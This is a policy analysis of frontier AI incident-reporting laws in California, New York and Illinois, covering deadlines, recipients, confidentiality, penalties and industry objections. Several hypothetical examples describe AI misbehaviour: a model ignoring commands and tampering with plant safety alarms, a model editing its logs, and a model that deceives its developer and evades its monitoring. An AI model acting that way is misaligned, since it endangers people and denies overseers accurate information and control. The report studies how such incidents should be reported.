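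Under the late reading, the delay also has no upper limit, because SB 53's reporting section does not set a time by which an investigation must end. If the review took two months instead of six days, the report would be due after about 75 days, so the due date would depend much more on the committee's speed than on the length of the deadline. A determination-based clock would weaken New York's rule in the same way. If a company there could wait for its own decision, its report would be due on day 9 instead of day 4. The five-day delay is the same as in California, but it would more than double the time the company has.

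Now suppose the same model still controls valves at two other plants. If the developer realizes this at hour 20, it must alert a suitable authority by hour 44. If it doesn't realize this until hour 50, the alert is due by hour 74, because the clock starts when it discovers the danger.

A company that equated discovery with a formal determination would delay the emergency alert until day 7. In New York, the alert would then be due three days after the routine report, which can't be what the legislature intended. The same reasoning applies to SB 53, which uses "discovering" for the 15-day clock and "discovers" for the 24-hour clock in the same subdivision. A 24-hour alert would serve little purpose if it could wait for a committee meeting, so "discovers" probably refers to a point before any formal determination. It would be strange for "discovering" to mean something else one paragraph earlier.

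From January 2027, a developer working in all three states will have to write its report by hour 92. It could send OES a copy at the same time, and most companies probably will. But SB 53 won't require this until about day 16, so California officials could learn of an incident at a California company well after New York officials do.

### Deadlines in other fields

The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines both have precedents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a personal data breach, starting when they become aware of it. Banks and insurers supervised by New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive the RAISE Act reports, have 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident after determining that one has occurred. Like Illinois, the federal cyber-reporting law CIRCIA starts the 72 hours when an organization reasonably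 believes an incident has occurred. Drug makers have 15 calendar days to report a serious and unexpected side effect to the US Food and Drug Administration.

The drug rule gives SB 53 less support than the matching number of days suggests, because its clock starts when the company first receives the information. A manufacturer that gets a doctor's letter can't wait until it has decided whether the drug was to blame. On the late reading, SB 53 would be considerably looser than the drug rule. The reports also serve different purposes. Drug regulators mostly look for patterns across many cases, so two weeks makes little difference to them. Victims of a data breach can change their passwords or freeze their credit, so hours matter. A frontier AI incident might resemble either, but so few reports are expected that the case for using them to find patterns is weak.

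Under the EU's rules for the most capable AI models, the reporting deadline depends on the type of harm. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), but sets no fixed deadline. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets specific deadlines. It is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign as a way of complying with the act.

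| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The clock starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company only has to suspect that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm, not prove it. The code allows exceptions only in exceptional circumstances.

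The European code would allow 15 days to report the injuries at the chemical plant, about the same as SB 53 on the early reading and far longer than New York allows. If a worker had died, the code would allow 10 days, still more than three times New York's limit. For a theft of weights in which nobody was hurt, the code sets a five-day deadline, while the American laws require no report.

The code sets a shorter deadline for a blackout than for a death. A plausible reason is that officials can still limit the damage from a blackout. If so, the code's deadlines depend on how much a quick report can achieve, which is a better basis than how bad the outcome was. The states' 24-hour track also depends on danger that has not yet passed, but it has only one category, compared with the code's four.

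### Early warning and accuracy

A short deadline lets other people act on the report sooner. Officials could warn other plants that use the same model, for example. It also makes the company start gathering evidence sooner, when less of it has been lost. The European code gives the loss of evidence as a reason for companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time they learn of an incident the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

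The case for a longer deadline is that first accounts are often wrong. In the first hours, a developer may not know whether the model ignored a command or never received it because of a faulty network. A report that wrongly blames the model could send officials after the wrong problem. Writing the report also takes time from the engineers who should be fixing the fault, and a company under time pressure may let its lawyers write something vague. Fifteen days gives the developer time to explain the cause properly.

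Splitting the report in two resolves most of this conflict. The company first files a short notice of what it knows and later sends a fuller account. The EU does this for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI used in medical devices and hiring. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the AI Act explicitly permits an incomplete first report for these systems, followed by a complete one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes early warning as one of the reporting system's aims, which would be hard to meet if companies had to finish investigating before they reported.

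Under the code of practice, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the model involved, the chain of events, and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company notes any facts it lacks. Root-cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The American laws adopt only the first half of this approach. The first report they require is short enough for a competent employee to write in an hour. All three enacted laws then provide that a developer that learns more "may file an amended report". If the chemical company reports two minor injuries on day 4 and learns on day 10 that the model had tampered with the safety alarms, these provisions don't require it to tell anyone.

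Making updates optional matters most where the deadline is shortest, because a report written by hour 92 will have little detail and the state will need a follow-up. DFS has a general power to make rules, which OES lacks, so it might be able to require updates. A company could object, though, that a rule can't require what the statute says it "may" do.

Honest mistakes in an early report should carry little legal risk. New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Companies may still worry that a frank report will help someone sue them. The European code recognizes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the reporting sections of the American laws have no such provision. The research organization GovAI goes further in *Improving Frontier AI Incident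 Reporting Regimes*, recommending a trial of safe harbors, which shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

The need for accuracy justifies allowing 15 days for a full account, which SB 53 never requires, but not for a short first report that the developer can amend. The 24-hour alert covers the cases where waiting is most dangerous, but it leaves out deception that poses no immediate physical threat. A model that has learned to evade its developer's monitoring could therefore remain in use inside the company for two weeks before the developer had to tell the state. A deadline of 72 hours from reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, followed by mandatory updates, would serve both speed and accuracy better than any of the enacted laws does.

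### What happens when a deadline is missed

All three enacted state laws require developers to report within a stated time, so a late report is a violation. However, the states can fine only large frontier developers. Illinois and New York have the same maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and in both states the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

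The reporting fines don't grow with each day of delay. By contrast, a company that fails to file its disclosure statement, a form that lists its owners and contacts, can owe $1,000 a day under the same Illinois act. A company that realizes on day 30 that it should have reported on day 4 risks a fine by coming forward and owes no extra daily amount if it stays quiet. A court could treat concealment as more severe than lateness, but the maximum fine for either is $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

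By contrast, SB 1047 would have imposed a civil penalty for a late report only if the delay itself caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In the chemical plant example, the gas injured the workers before any report was due, so reporting at hour 200 instead of hour 92 would not have caused their injuries. Unless the delay led to further harm or an imminent threat, it would have carried no civil penalty.

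If the delay had led to an injury at a second plant, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that cost more than $100 million to train, that is over $10 million, at least ten times the maximum for a first violation under the enacted laws.

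## Who receives the reports, and who else may read them?

A developer can meet its deadline with a report of about fifty words, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

For the chemical plant accident, the developer could give the date, write that a loss of control caused bodily injury, describe the gas release in a sentence, and say that the incident did not involve internal use of a model. The state would not know which model was involved, whether the same model runs other plants, or what the developer had done in response.

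Officials would have to ask the developer. New York makes this a little easier by requiring each large frontier developer to give the DFS office a named contact to receive its inquiries, but neither reporting section requires the developer to answer them.

New York could fix this by rule. The New York State Senate's text lets the office consider further reporting requirements and gives "post-critical safety incident information" as an example. This gives the office a good answer if a company argues that a rule can't require updates because the act makes amended reports optional. In California, OES could presumably add questions to its form, since SB 53 lists what the form must include but doesn't rule out other questions. But without a general power to make rules, OES would struggle to compel answers.

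Earlier texts required even less. SB 1047 did not specify what an incident report must contain. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 listed three items, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the question about internal use came later.

### From the Attorney General to an emergency agency

California's legislators changed the recipient of these reports more than once. According to the California Legislature's summary of an early draft of SB 1047, developers would have reported to a Frontier Model Division, a new body in the state's Department of Technology that would also have decided how they reported. The version legislators passed named the Attorney General instead. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also named the Attorney General, but the final act names the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and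 wildfires.

SB 53's reporting section doesn't explain the change. One plausible reason is that OES is better placed to act on a warning. It already works with fire, police and health agencies, and it runs the reporting portal through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, as Cal OES's page shows. Another is that companies may write more frankly to an agency that can't sue them. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, so a report sent there would go to an office that could sue the company. The final act only partly separates receiving reports from enforcing the law, because OES may pass reports to other state agencies, presumably including the Attorney General's office.

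However, OES can do little with what it learns. It must review each developer's report, but it can't order a developer to switch a model off. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that OES has no clear power to make companies change their behavior. It adds that both OES and the Attorney General need access to specialists who can evaluate these incidents. OES has begun to hire some, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. Giving OES more power would require new legislation, and a state report described in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends letting the state order emergency shutdowns.

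New York put its office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. State officials presented this as building on what the department already had, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The department's experience with cybersecurity reports should help it handle urgent and sensitive filings. But bank supervision is poor preparation for judging whether a model has deceived its developer, and the office will have to build that expertise nearly from nothing. It got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). It should have money to hire more, because the act charges large frontier developers for the office's running costs.

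The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It opened its RAISE Portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that criticizes the act's secrecy.

### Reports from the public

Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through the same OES portal as the companies, and New York must offer a similar channel.

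The laws call for the same four items in reports from the public as in reports from companies, although members of the public may not know all four. An injured worker at the chemical plant could give the date and describe the gas release, but would have little idea whether the accident met the legal definition and might not know who developed the model. A good form would let people leave those items blank.

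A more serious weakness is that the agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The public channel is most valuable as a check on companies that don't report their own incidents. If a worker has reported an accident and the developer hasn't by the deadline, officials have a strong reason to suspect a violation, but they won't notice unless somebody reads the worker's report. Because so few incidents qualify, most public reports will probably concern things the laws don't cover, such as a chatbot's bad advice. Legislators understandably didn't want to make a small office study them all, but requiring a brief check of each one would have added little work.

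### Which other officials may see a report

In California, OES or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to the text on Counsel Stack. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. New York's office may send a report to any other governmental entity, and may consider the same risks but doesn't have to.

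Because SB 53 requires officials only to "strongly consider" the risks, an official who weighs them and then sends the report has complied. The wording will probably still influence cautious officials, because California's act lists only reasons to withhold a report. New York's also lists reasons to share one, including the incident's severity, any continuing risk, and the need to coordinate with others. New York's office must also consider sending reports to the Attorney General where appropriate, so developers there should assume that the Attorney General, who can fine them, may read their reports.

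California's list of recipients leaves out cities, counties and, on the natural reading of "state agencies", other states. If a model injured people at a plant in Ohio, it isn't clear that OES could forward the report to Ohio's regulators. New York's broader wording seems to allow it. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. Access to that platform would be a benefit of putting the office in a financial regulator, and the exchange could include states that have no frontier AI law.

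A report may lose some of its protection when it leaves the state. New York's act keeps a forwarded report exempt from New York's public-records law, but it can't change the records laws of other states or the federal government. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but that exemption might not cover everything in a report. Officials therefore have a practical reason to agree on confidentiality before they share one.

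A developer that complies through an approved federal reporting standard must send New York's office a copy of each report, but SB 53 does not require developers to send copies to OES.

### What the public can see

Public-records laws let anyone request government documents, but the two enacted laws exempt incident reports from these requests. The exemptions have no end date and are broad enough to include reports submitted by the public. They don't stop anyone from speaking publicly about an incident, so an injured worker can still talk to a newspaper and a developer can publish its own report.

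SB 1047 did not exempt incident reports from public records requests. It exempted two other kinds of document, the developer's safety protocol and the auditor's report. California's constitution requires legislators to justify new limits on public access, and the justification in SB 1047 also mentions only those two. Anyone could therefore have requested an incident report from the Attorney General. Many requests would probably have failed, because the state's Public Records Act has general exemptions, including one for the Attorney General's investigation files. But the Attorney General would have had to base each refusal on one of those exemptions.

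It is unclear whether this was deliberate. Sealing a company's safety plan but not the account of how the plan failed would be odd, which suggests an oversight. But SB 1047 also let the Attorney General publish an employee's complaint, with sensitive parts removed, if that served the public interest, so its drafters were evidently willing to let the public read about some safety problems.

Under the enacted laws, the public will learn about incidents mainly from yearly summaries. OES must produce its first by January 1, 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports owed to the legislature, also gives the 2027 date. Each summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the agency has reviewed. New York's must also cover anything else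 the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes it recommends to the act.

The July amendments to SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to publish the summary. The final act only requires OES to send it to the Legislature and the Governor. This probably makes little difference. The records exemption covers the underlying reports but not the summary, so the public should be able to get a copy.

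Anonymity is difficult with so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The number may well have grown since, but it is still small, and New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. If a summary described a gas release at a chemical plant, people in the industry could probably work out whose model was responsible. To prevent this, an agency might have to report the accident only as a count, such as "loss of control: 1". Both laws also bar the agencies from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

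| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of an incident report | None listed | Four items | The same four; the office may consider requiring more |
| Recipient | Attorney General | OES | DFS office |
| Specific exemption from public-records requests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trade-secret and security risks when officials share a report | No rule | Officials must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them |
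| First yearly summary | None required | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

### How much secrecy is justified?

A company has three main reasons to want its reports kept confidential. They might expose trade secrets, describe unfixed weaknesses, or give evidence to people who sue it. California's legislature accepted versions of the first two in 2024, when it wrote in SB 1047 that unredacted protocols and audits might contain proprietary information or threaten public safety if disclosed. The enacted laws list the same concerns among the risks of sharing a report.

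The trade-secret argument for confidentiality is weak for the reports these laws require, because the developer writes the report itself and can describe an injury in two plain sentences without revealing how it trained the model. The argument would be much stronger if the state asked for logs, test results or details of the company's monitoring, and confidentiality should allow the state to ask for them. California and New York instead let developers file very short reports and also bar the public from requesting them.

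The argument about unfixed weaknesses is better. A report on a deceptive model might explain how the model got around its developer's monitoring, and someone could use that explanation to attack the same system. This is a good reason to delay publishing a report, but not to seal it forever. Security researchers commonly keep a software flaw secret while its maker prepares a fix, and then publish the details. A weakness in an AI model can take longer to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model, and other companies' models may share the flaw. That could justify a longer delay. The possibility of a shared flaw is also a reason to warn the other companies, which neither act expressly provides for.

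The exemptions stop the public from getting a report from the state, but an injured worker who sues the developer can still ask a court to order the company to hand over its own copy. Neither reporting section makes that copy privileged. New York's act bars private suits over violations of the act and preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. But it leaves existing legal remedies in place, so the worker could still sue for negligence.

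The approach in aviation is almost the opposite. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports, but federal law bars their use as evidence in suits for damages. The comparison isn't exact, because the board investigates accidents itself, while an AI developer reports on its own incidents. Still, it shows that a legislature can address the fear of lawsuits and let the public read about accidents.

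Critics complain that sealed reports will teach people outside the receiving agency very little. LawAI notes that the public may be unable to see the reports and that their consequences are unclear. The texts of the laws largely support this criticism as far as the public is concerned. After an accident at one chemical plant, the owner of another plant that uses the same model has no right to see the report, and neither law requires the state or the developer to warn the second plant. A yearly summary could arrive many months too late and might not identify the model.

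The complaint is weaker for other agencies. Both laws let officials share reports fairly widely but never require it, so how much other agencies see will depend on what OES and DIGIT do. *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as one of the design choices California still has to make. A sensible procedure would send a report on a chemical accident to workplace-safety and environmental officials within hours, and the laws allow this, at least within state government.

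Secrecy also makes the duty harder to enforce. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report an incident, but the employee can't check by requesting the report from OES. LawAI suggests that companies therefore have an incentive to tell their staff when they have reported an urgent incident, so that nobody goes to the Attorney General unnecessarily. A company that hadn't reported could say nothing. A public log listing only each filing's date and company name would let employees check without revealing technical details.

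As another compromise, the federal vaccine-safety database publishes individual reports and names the manufacturer but removes information that identifies the patient. The state AI laws will probably withhold the developer's name as well, which is the detail customers most need.

### Separate summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries can therefore cover a model that the company uses to write software or do research before releasing it.

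The default schedule is every three months. In California the developer may specify another reasonable schedule and notify OES in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to the change, so it could refuse a company that wanted to report once a year.

The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites, with redactions where necessary. Under the final act, developers instead send OES a confidential summary, which is exempt from public-records requests. This was a substantial loss for outside researchers, who cannot check the summaries. But confidentiality may have made the summaries more candid, since a company has little reason to publish an alarming account of an unreleased model.

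Officials must restrict "any reports related to internal use" to staff with "a specific need to know" in California and to authorized staff in New York. These reports could include incident reports as well as the regular summaries. If so, the answer to the incident form's fourth question, about internal use, also determines who inside the agency may open the report. New York's office may forward the summaries to other governmental entities, but California's sharing clause doesn't mention the summaries, so they will probably stay within OES.

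New York's exemption for the summaries contains what looks like a drafting error. It refers to assessments submitted under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The drafters probably adapted California's wording and moved the duty without updating the reference. Someone requesting a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. A court would probably reject the argument, because the act also requires a way to submit the summaries confidentially. The legislature could easily correct the reference.

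Officials could learn from the summaries about some events that the incident definition leaves out. If the developer of the model that edited its logs decided the episode fell short of a critical safety incident, it would not have to file an incident report. But if it discussed the episode in its next assessment of internal risk, the summary might mention it. The state still depends on the company's choices, because the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and the company decides what to include in a summary.

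## What did industry say about the burden, and did it move the deadlines?

Trade associations fought SB 1047 and SB 53 on many points but wrote little about incident reporting. Their letters did not change the 15-day deadline in SB 53, although lawmakers narrowed the list of reportable events partly to meet opponents' concerns. In New York, Governor Hochul tried to replace the 72-hour deadline with California's 15-day one, but the legislature insisted on keeping it at 72 hours.

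### How often reporting came up

California's committee analyses quote letters from a bill's supporters and opponents. Two cover SB 1047: the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from April, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from June. The same Assembly committee analyzed SB 53 in July 2025, and its staff analyzed it again in September. The table shows quotations from these analyses' summaries of the opposition. The Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group, and CalChamber is the California Chamber of Commerce.

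| Bill and date | Opponent | On incident reporting | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Coalition of industry associations | Nothing | Overlap with federal standards; a patchwork of state laws |
| SB 1047, April and June 2024 | Chamber of Progress | Nothing | Special treatment for the largest existing models |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | CalChamber and allies | Nothing | Vague or infeasible duties; harsh penalties; liability for misuse by others |
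| SB 53, July 2025 | Chamber of Progress | Nothing | Vague definition of catastrophic risk; detailed safety protocols and public reports |
| SB 53, July 2025 | CalChamber and allies | 15 days too rigid; vague triggers; no control over other companies' products | Focus on developer size; detailed disclosures; whistleblower rules; penalties |
| SB 53, September 2025 | CalChamber and two technology trade groups | 15 days still too rigid | Developer size; modified models; trade secrets; whistleblower rules; penalties |

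Only CalChamber's coalition raised incident reporting, and only against SB 53. Reporting was a small part of its case. In July the coalition gave the 15-day deadline two sentences in a list of "additional considerations" near the end of its letter. In September it repeated them almost word for word, under a heading that also covered fines and the lack of a chance to correct violations.

Committee staff choose which passages to quote, so the full letters may have contained more. But the April 2024 version of SB 1047 already had a 72-hour deadline, and under it the state would also have published anonymized versions of the incident reports. If either had been a major objection, it would probably have appeared in the summaries.

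The lack of interest may be partly due to who the opponents were. Nineteen organizations had registered outright opposition to SB 1047 by June 2024, including associations of fuel retailers and land-title companies. None was a frontier developer, and many represented businesses that would never have to file a report.

The developers most affected have been fairly relaxed about the reporting duty. Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter that listed the 15-day deadline among the bill's requirements. It wrote that these requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, but the practices it described were publishing safety policies and model documentation, not reporting accidents to the state. OpenAI proposed a federal reporting duty in June 2026. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of that proposal, that OpenAI set no reporting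 deadline.

### Is there enough time to establish the facts?

CalChamber's coalition argued that "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery". It accepted that 15 days might generally be reasonable, but wanted flexibility for companies still investigating.

Working out why a model ignored a command could clearly take months. But SB 53 requires the developer to file only a short form within 15 days, and the developer can amend it later. The objection to the deadline would be much stronger if the law required a root cause by then.

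The coalition's remedy also goes too far, because if the deadline moved whenever an investigation continued, the company would decide when to tell the state about the incident. Letting companies mark missing facts as unknown, as the European code of practice does, would address the same concern without extending the deadline.

The argument that 72 hours is too short has some merit, because a company might not know by then whether a model caused an injury. A reasonable-belief trigger partly addresses this problem, and 72 hours is enough time for a short notice, though not for an explanation.

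Industry's remaining concern was being fined for an honest mistake. The coalition asked for a 60-day right to cure, a period in which a company can fix a violation without penalty. The July 2025 committee amendments temporarily included a 30-day version for late reports. A company that unknowingly missed the deadline, without creating a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, would have had 30 days to file after the Attorney General notified it. It would have faced a fine, of up to $10,000, only if it missed that second deadline.

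By September, SB 53 no longer included the right to cure, and the coalition complained that the bill imposed a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. That figure is a maximum, so a court could impose far less. But the coalition had a point, since the July version was much more lenient toward companies that were honestly late. The same round of changes cut the highest possible fine to $1 million from $10 million, which the July version reserved for companies that repeatedly and knowingly committed dangerous violations. The final penalties are therefore potentially harsher on careless companies and more lenient toward the worst offenders. This is hard to defend in a reporting law, which should penalize companies only lightly when they come forward late.

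None of the opponents in the table argued that reporting diverts staff during a crisis, and that objection is weak against a form with four short items. The 24-hour alert could interrupt engineers at a worse moment, but it applies only when someone is in imminent danger, and someone other than the engineers can call the police. Large developers must also send OES summaries of internal risk every three months, which the coalition did call unnecessarily frequent. Those summaries probably take more work than a rare incident report.

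### Would vague triggers produce too many reports?

In July 2025, CalChamber's coalition asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" from the definition of a critical safety incident. Vague triggers can lead companies to report anything doubtful to protect themselves, and officials may then miss the serious cases among the trivial ones.

This is much less of a problem for frontier AI because so few companies develop it. In 2024, Senator Wiener described SB 1047 as covering a "very small handful" of developers, and Khan puts the current number of frontier labs at roughly five. If five companies each filed one doubtful report every week, OES would receive 260 a year. A small team could read that many short reports and might learn something from them.

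Underreporting seems the greater risk. A company that doubts whether an event qualifies can save itself trouble by deciding that it doesn't, and the state will often have no way to find out. Confidentiality gives the company less to lose by reporting a doubtful case, but the company may still worry that the report will lead to an investigation.

Legislators responded to the opposition mainly by narrowing the definition of a reportable incident, which didn't always make it clearer. Unauthorized access to a model's weights was one of the clearest triggers in the July text, but they limited it to cases where someone is hurt. They also narrowed "loss of control," a much vaguer trigger, but left the term undefined.

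The final definition has only four categories of incident and leaves out a fifth that would have been fairly easy to apply. The July committee amendments had added this category for when a model first reached one of its developer's own thresholds for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. A developer would have known when that happened, because the bill required it to set the thresholds and explain how it would test for them. The state would then have received a warning before any accident.

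### Incidents in other companies' products

The coalition's best objection was about models that other companies modify or build into their own products. The coalition called SB 53's approach to incidents "fundamentally incompatible" with the way the industry works, because a developer can't report what happens in a system it doesn't control.

This is true of models with published weights. Anyone can download and alter such a model, and the original developer may never hear of the result. Khan makes the same observation about OpenAI's proposal but concludes that a reporting duty based on what developers can observe leaves open models largely uncovered.

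The practical burden on developers is small. The deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident or reasonably believes one has occurred, so a company that knows nothing about an accident isn't late in reporting it. The case is harder when a developer reads in a newspaper that someone's altered copy of its model has injured a worker, because the July text covered incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models, which could include that copy.

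SB 1047 handled modified models better by limiting the reporting duty to the original model and the copies its developer controlled. In September, the coalition was still asking for a clear statement that SB 53's duties didn't cover models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. With that exclusion, the state would have lost some information about accidents with altered models. It might be better to require the company that deployed the altered model to report the accident, since it would have the logs.

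### Do state duties duplicate one another?

The coalition against SB 1047 warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". It also argued that the bill overlapped with President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies to notify the federal government when they trained certain powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. The two overlapped on testing but not on incident reporting, since neither of the order's requirements concerned accidents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

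Anthropic also said in its SB 53 letter that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but supported the bill because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI's later proposal would have Congress build on the state laws and then preempt state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that if preemption came before federal rules were in place, companies could go for a time without any working rules.

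For incident reports, duplication adds very little work because a company can send the same short report to California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 also prevents cities and counties from adding their own frontier-model rules. Both California's and New York's laws let a developer satisfy the state duty by meeting a designated federal standard that is equivalent or stricter.

The patchwork argument is stronger for the legal work of interpreting three slightly different statutes. For example, a lawyer has to check when each statute's reporting period starts. But a company mostly has to do this work once, and can reduce it by following the strictest rule everywhere.

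### Are smaller developers hit hardest?

Industry groups disagreed about how SB 53 treated small companies. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill's safety protocols would burden start-ups. CalChamber's coalition complained that the bill exempted smaller developers, even though they could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

The bill's sponsors replied in July that it would put no burden on smaller companies. That month's committee amendments limited incident reporting to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. For incident reporting, the sponsors' claim became less accurate in September, when a new version extended the duty to every frontier developer while raising the revenue threshold for most other duties to $500 million. CalChamber's coalition still criticized the bill for leaving out smaller companies, without acknowledging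 that they now had to report incidents.

Even with little revenue, a frontier developer is an unusual small business. The sponsors estimated that training a model above the 10^26 threshold costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up that can afford that has the resources to write a few paragraphs after someone is injured. The state also can't fine it for failing to do so.

### What the reports cost

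None of the opponents in the table gave a dollar figure for filing an incident report. A rough calculation suggests the cost is small. If lawyers and engineers spent 200 hours on one report at $500 an hour, the report would cost $100,000. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and most companies may go years without filing. Companies would also have to pay for logs and staff to detect incidents, but a responsible frontier developer needs those anyway.

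California's own costs may be larger. In its September analysis of SB 53, the committee reported an estimate that OES might need low millions of dollars a year, plus significant one-time spending to set up the reporting system. The estimate covers all of OES's work under the act, including handling the summaries of internal risk and writing annual reports. The Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand dollars more if it hired staff to enforce the act.

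With about five developers covered, California could spend several hundred thousand dollars a year on OES for each one. Most of that money would pay for keeping staff ready who understand the reports. OES may receive only a few reports, but the state would need those staff even if only one serious incident occurred. In New York, large developers pay for the office that receives the reports, which probably costs them more than reporting does.

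### The federal cyber-reporting law

The best-documented comparison is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) explains that the act will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that Congress passed it in 2022 amid concern over attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline.

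CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations, far more than any frontier AI law, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). *Cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure delayed to 2026*, an unsigned web page, reports that CISA estimates the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years. Even if companies paid all of that, the average would be about $8,200 per organization, or roughly $750 a year. Costs would vary widely, since many organizations will never report anything. But the average suggests that the total is high because the rule covers so many organizations, and that a 72-hour deadline isn't especially expensive for each one.

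More than four years after Congress acted, companies still don't have to file these reports, because the duty depends on a final rule that CISA hasn't issued. The rule was due in October 2025, but CISA postponed it to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025). A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed another round of public meetings until June, and CISA then aimed for September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The agency has since sent the rule to the White House budget office (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). On November 10, Mascellino reported that it was still awaiting White House review (*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

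The dispute has been mostly about scope. In *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), Wiley lists the main objections to the proposed rule:

- It would cover too many companies.
- Its definition of a reportable incident would flood CISA with minor cases.
- CISA had done too little to fit it together with other reporting rules.
- The reports would collect too much sensitive information from companies that had been attacked.

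The 72-hour deadline isn't on this list. Congress had already set it by statute, so companies had little reason to ask CISA to change it. Even so, the length of their objections to everything else suggests that a deadline is one of the easier parts of a reporting law to settle.

The government has at least promised to address duplication. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the CIRCIA rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

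Khan uses CIRCIA as a warning for AI legislation. She argues that the hard part is defining what triggers a report, because the definition determines whether the state learns of real incidents, gets mostly irrelevant reports, or hears nothing. The state AI laws avoided CIRCIA's delay by putting a complete definition in the statute. SB 53, for example, took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. But each company will have to interpret terms such as "loss of control" for itself, probably while dealing with an accident.

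### How 15 days and 24 hours got into SB 53

SB 53 began in 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency and reporting duties, including the 15-day deadline, in amendments dated July 8. CalChamber's coalition sent its letter objecting to the deadline's rigidity on July 12, so the letter can't have caused the change from SB 1047's 72 hours. Wiener may have chosen the longer period to avoid another veto, or after private talks with companies, but the committee's analysis doesn't explain why the deadline is 15 days.

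The 24-hour rule came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For its July 16 hearing, the committee compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which had recently passed with a 72-hour deadline. It asked whether an effective response required faster reports, and whether the Attorney General, then the designated recipient, was the right official to respond to an immediate threat.

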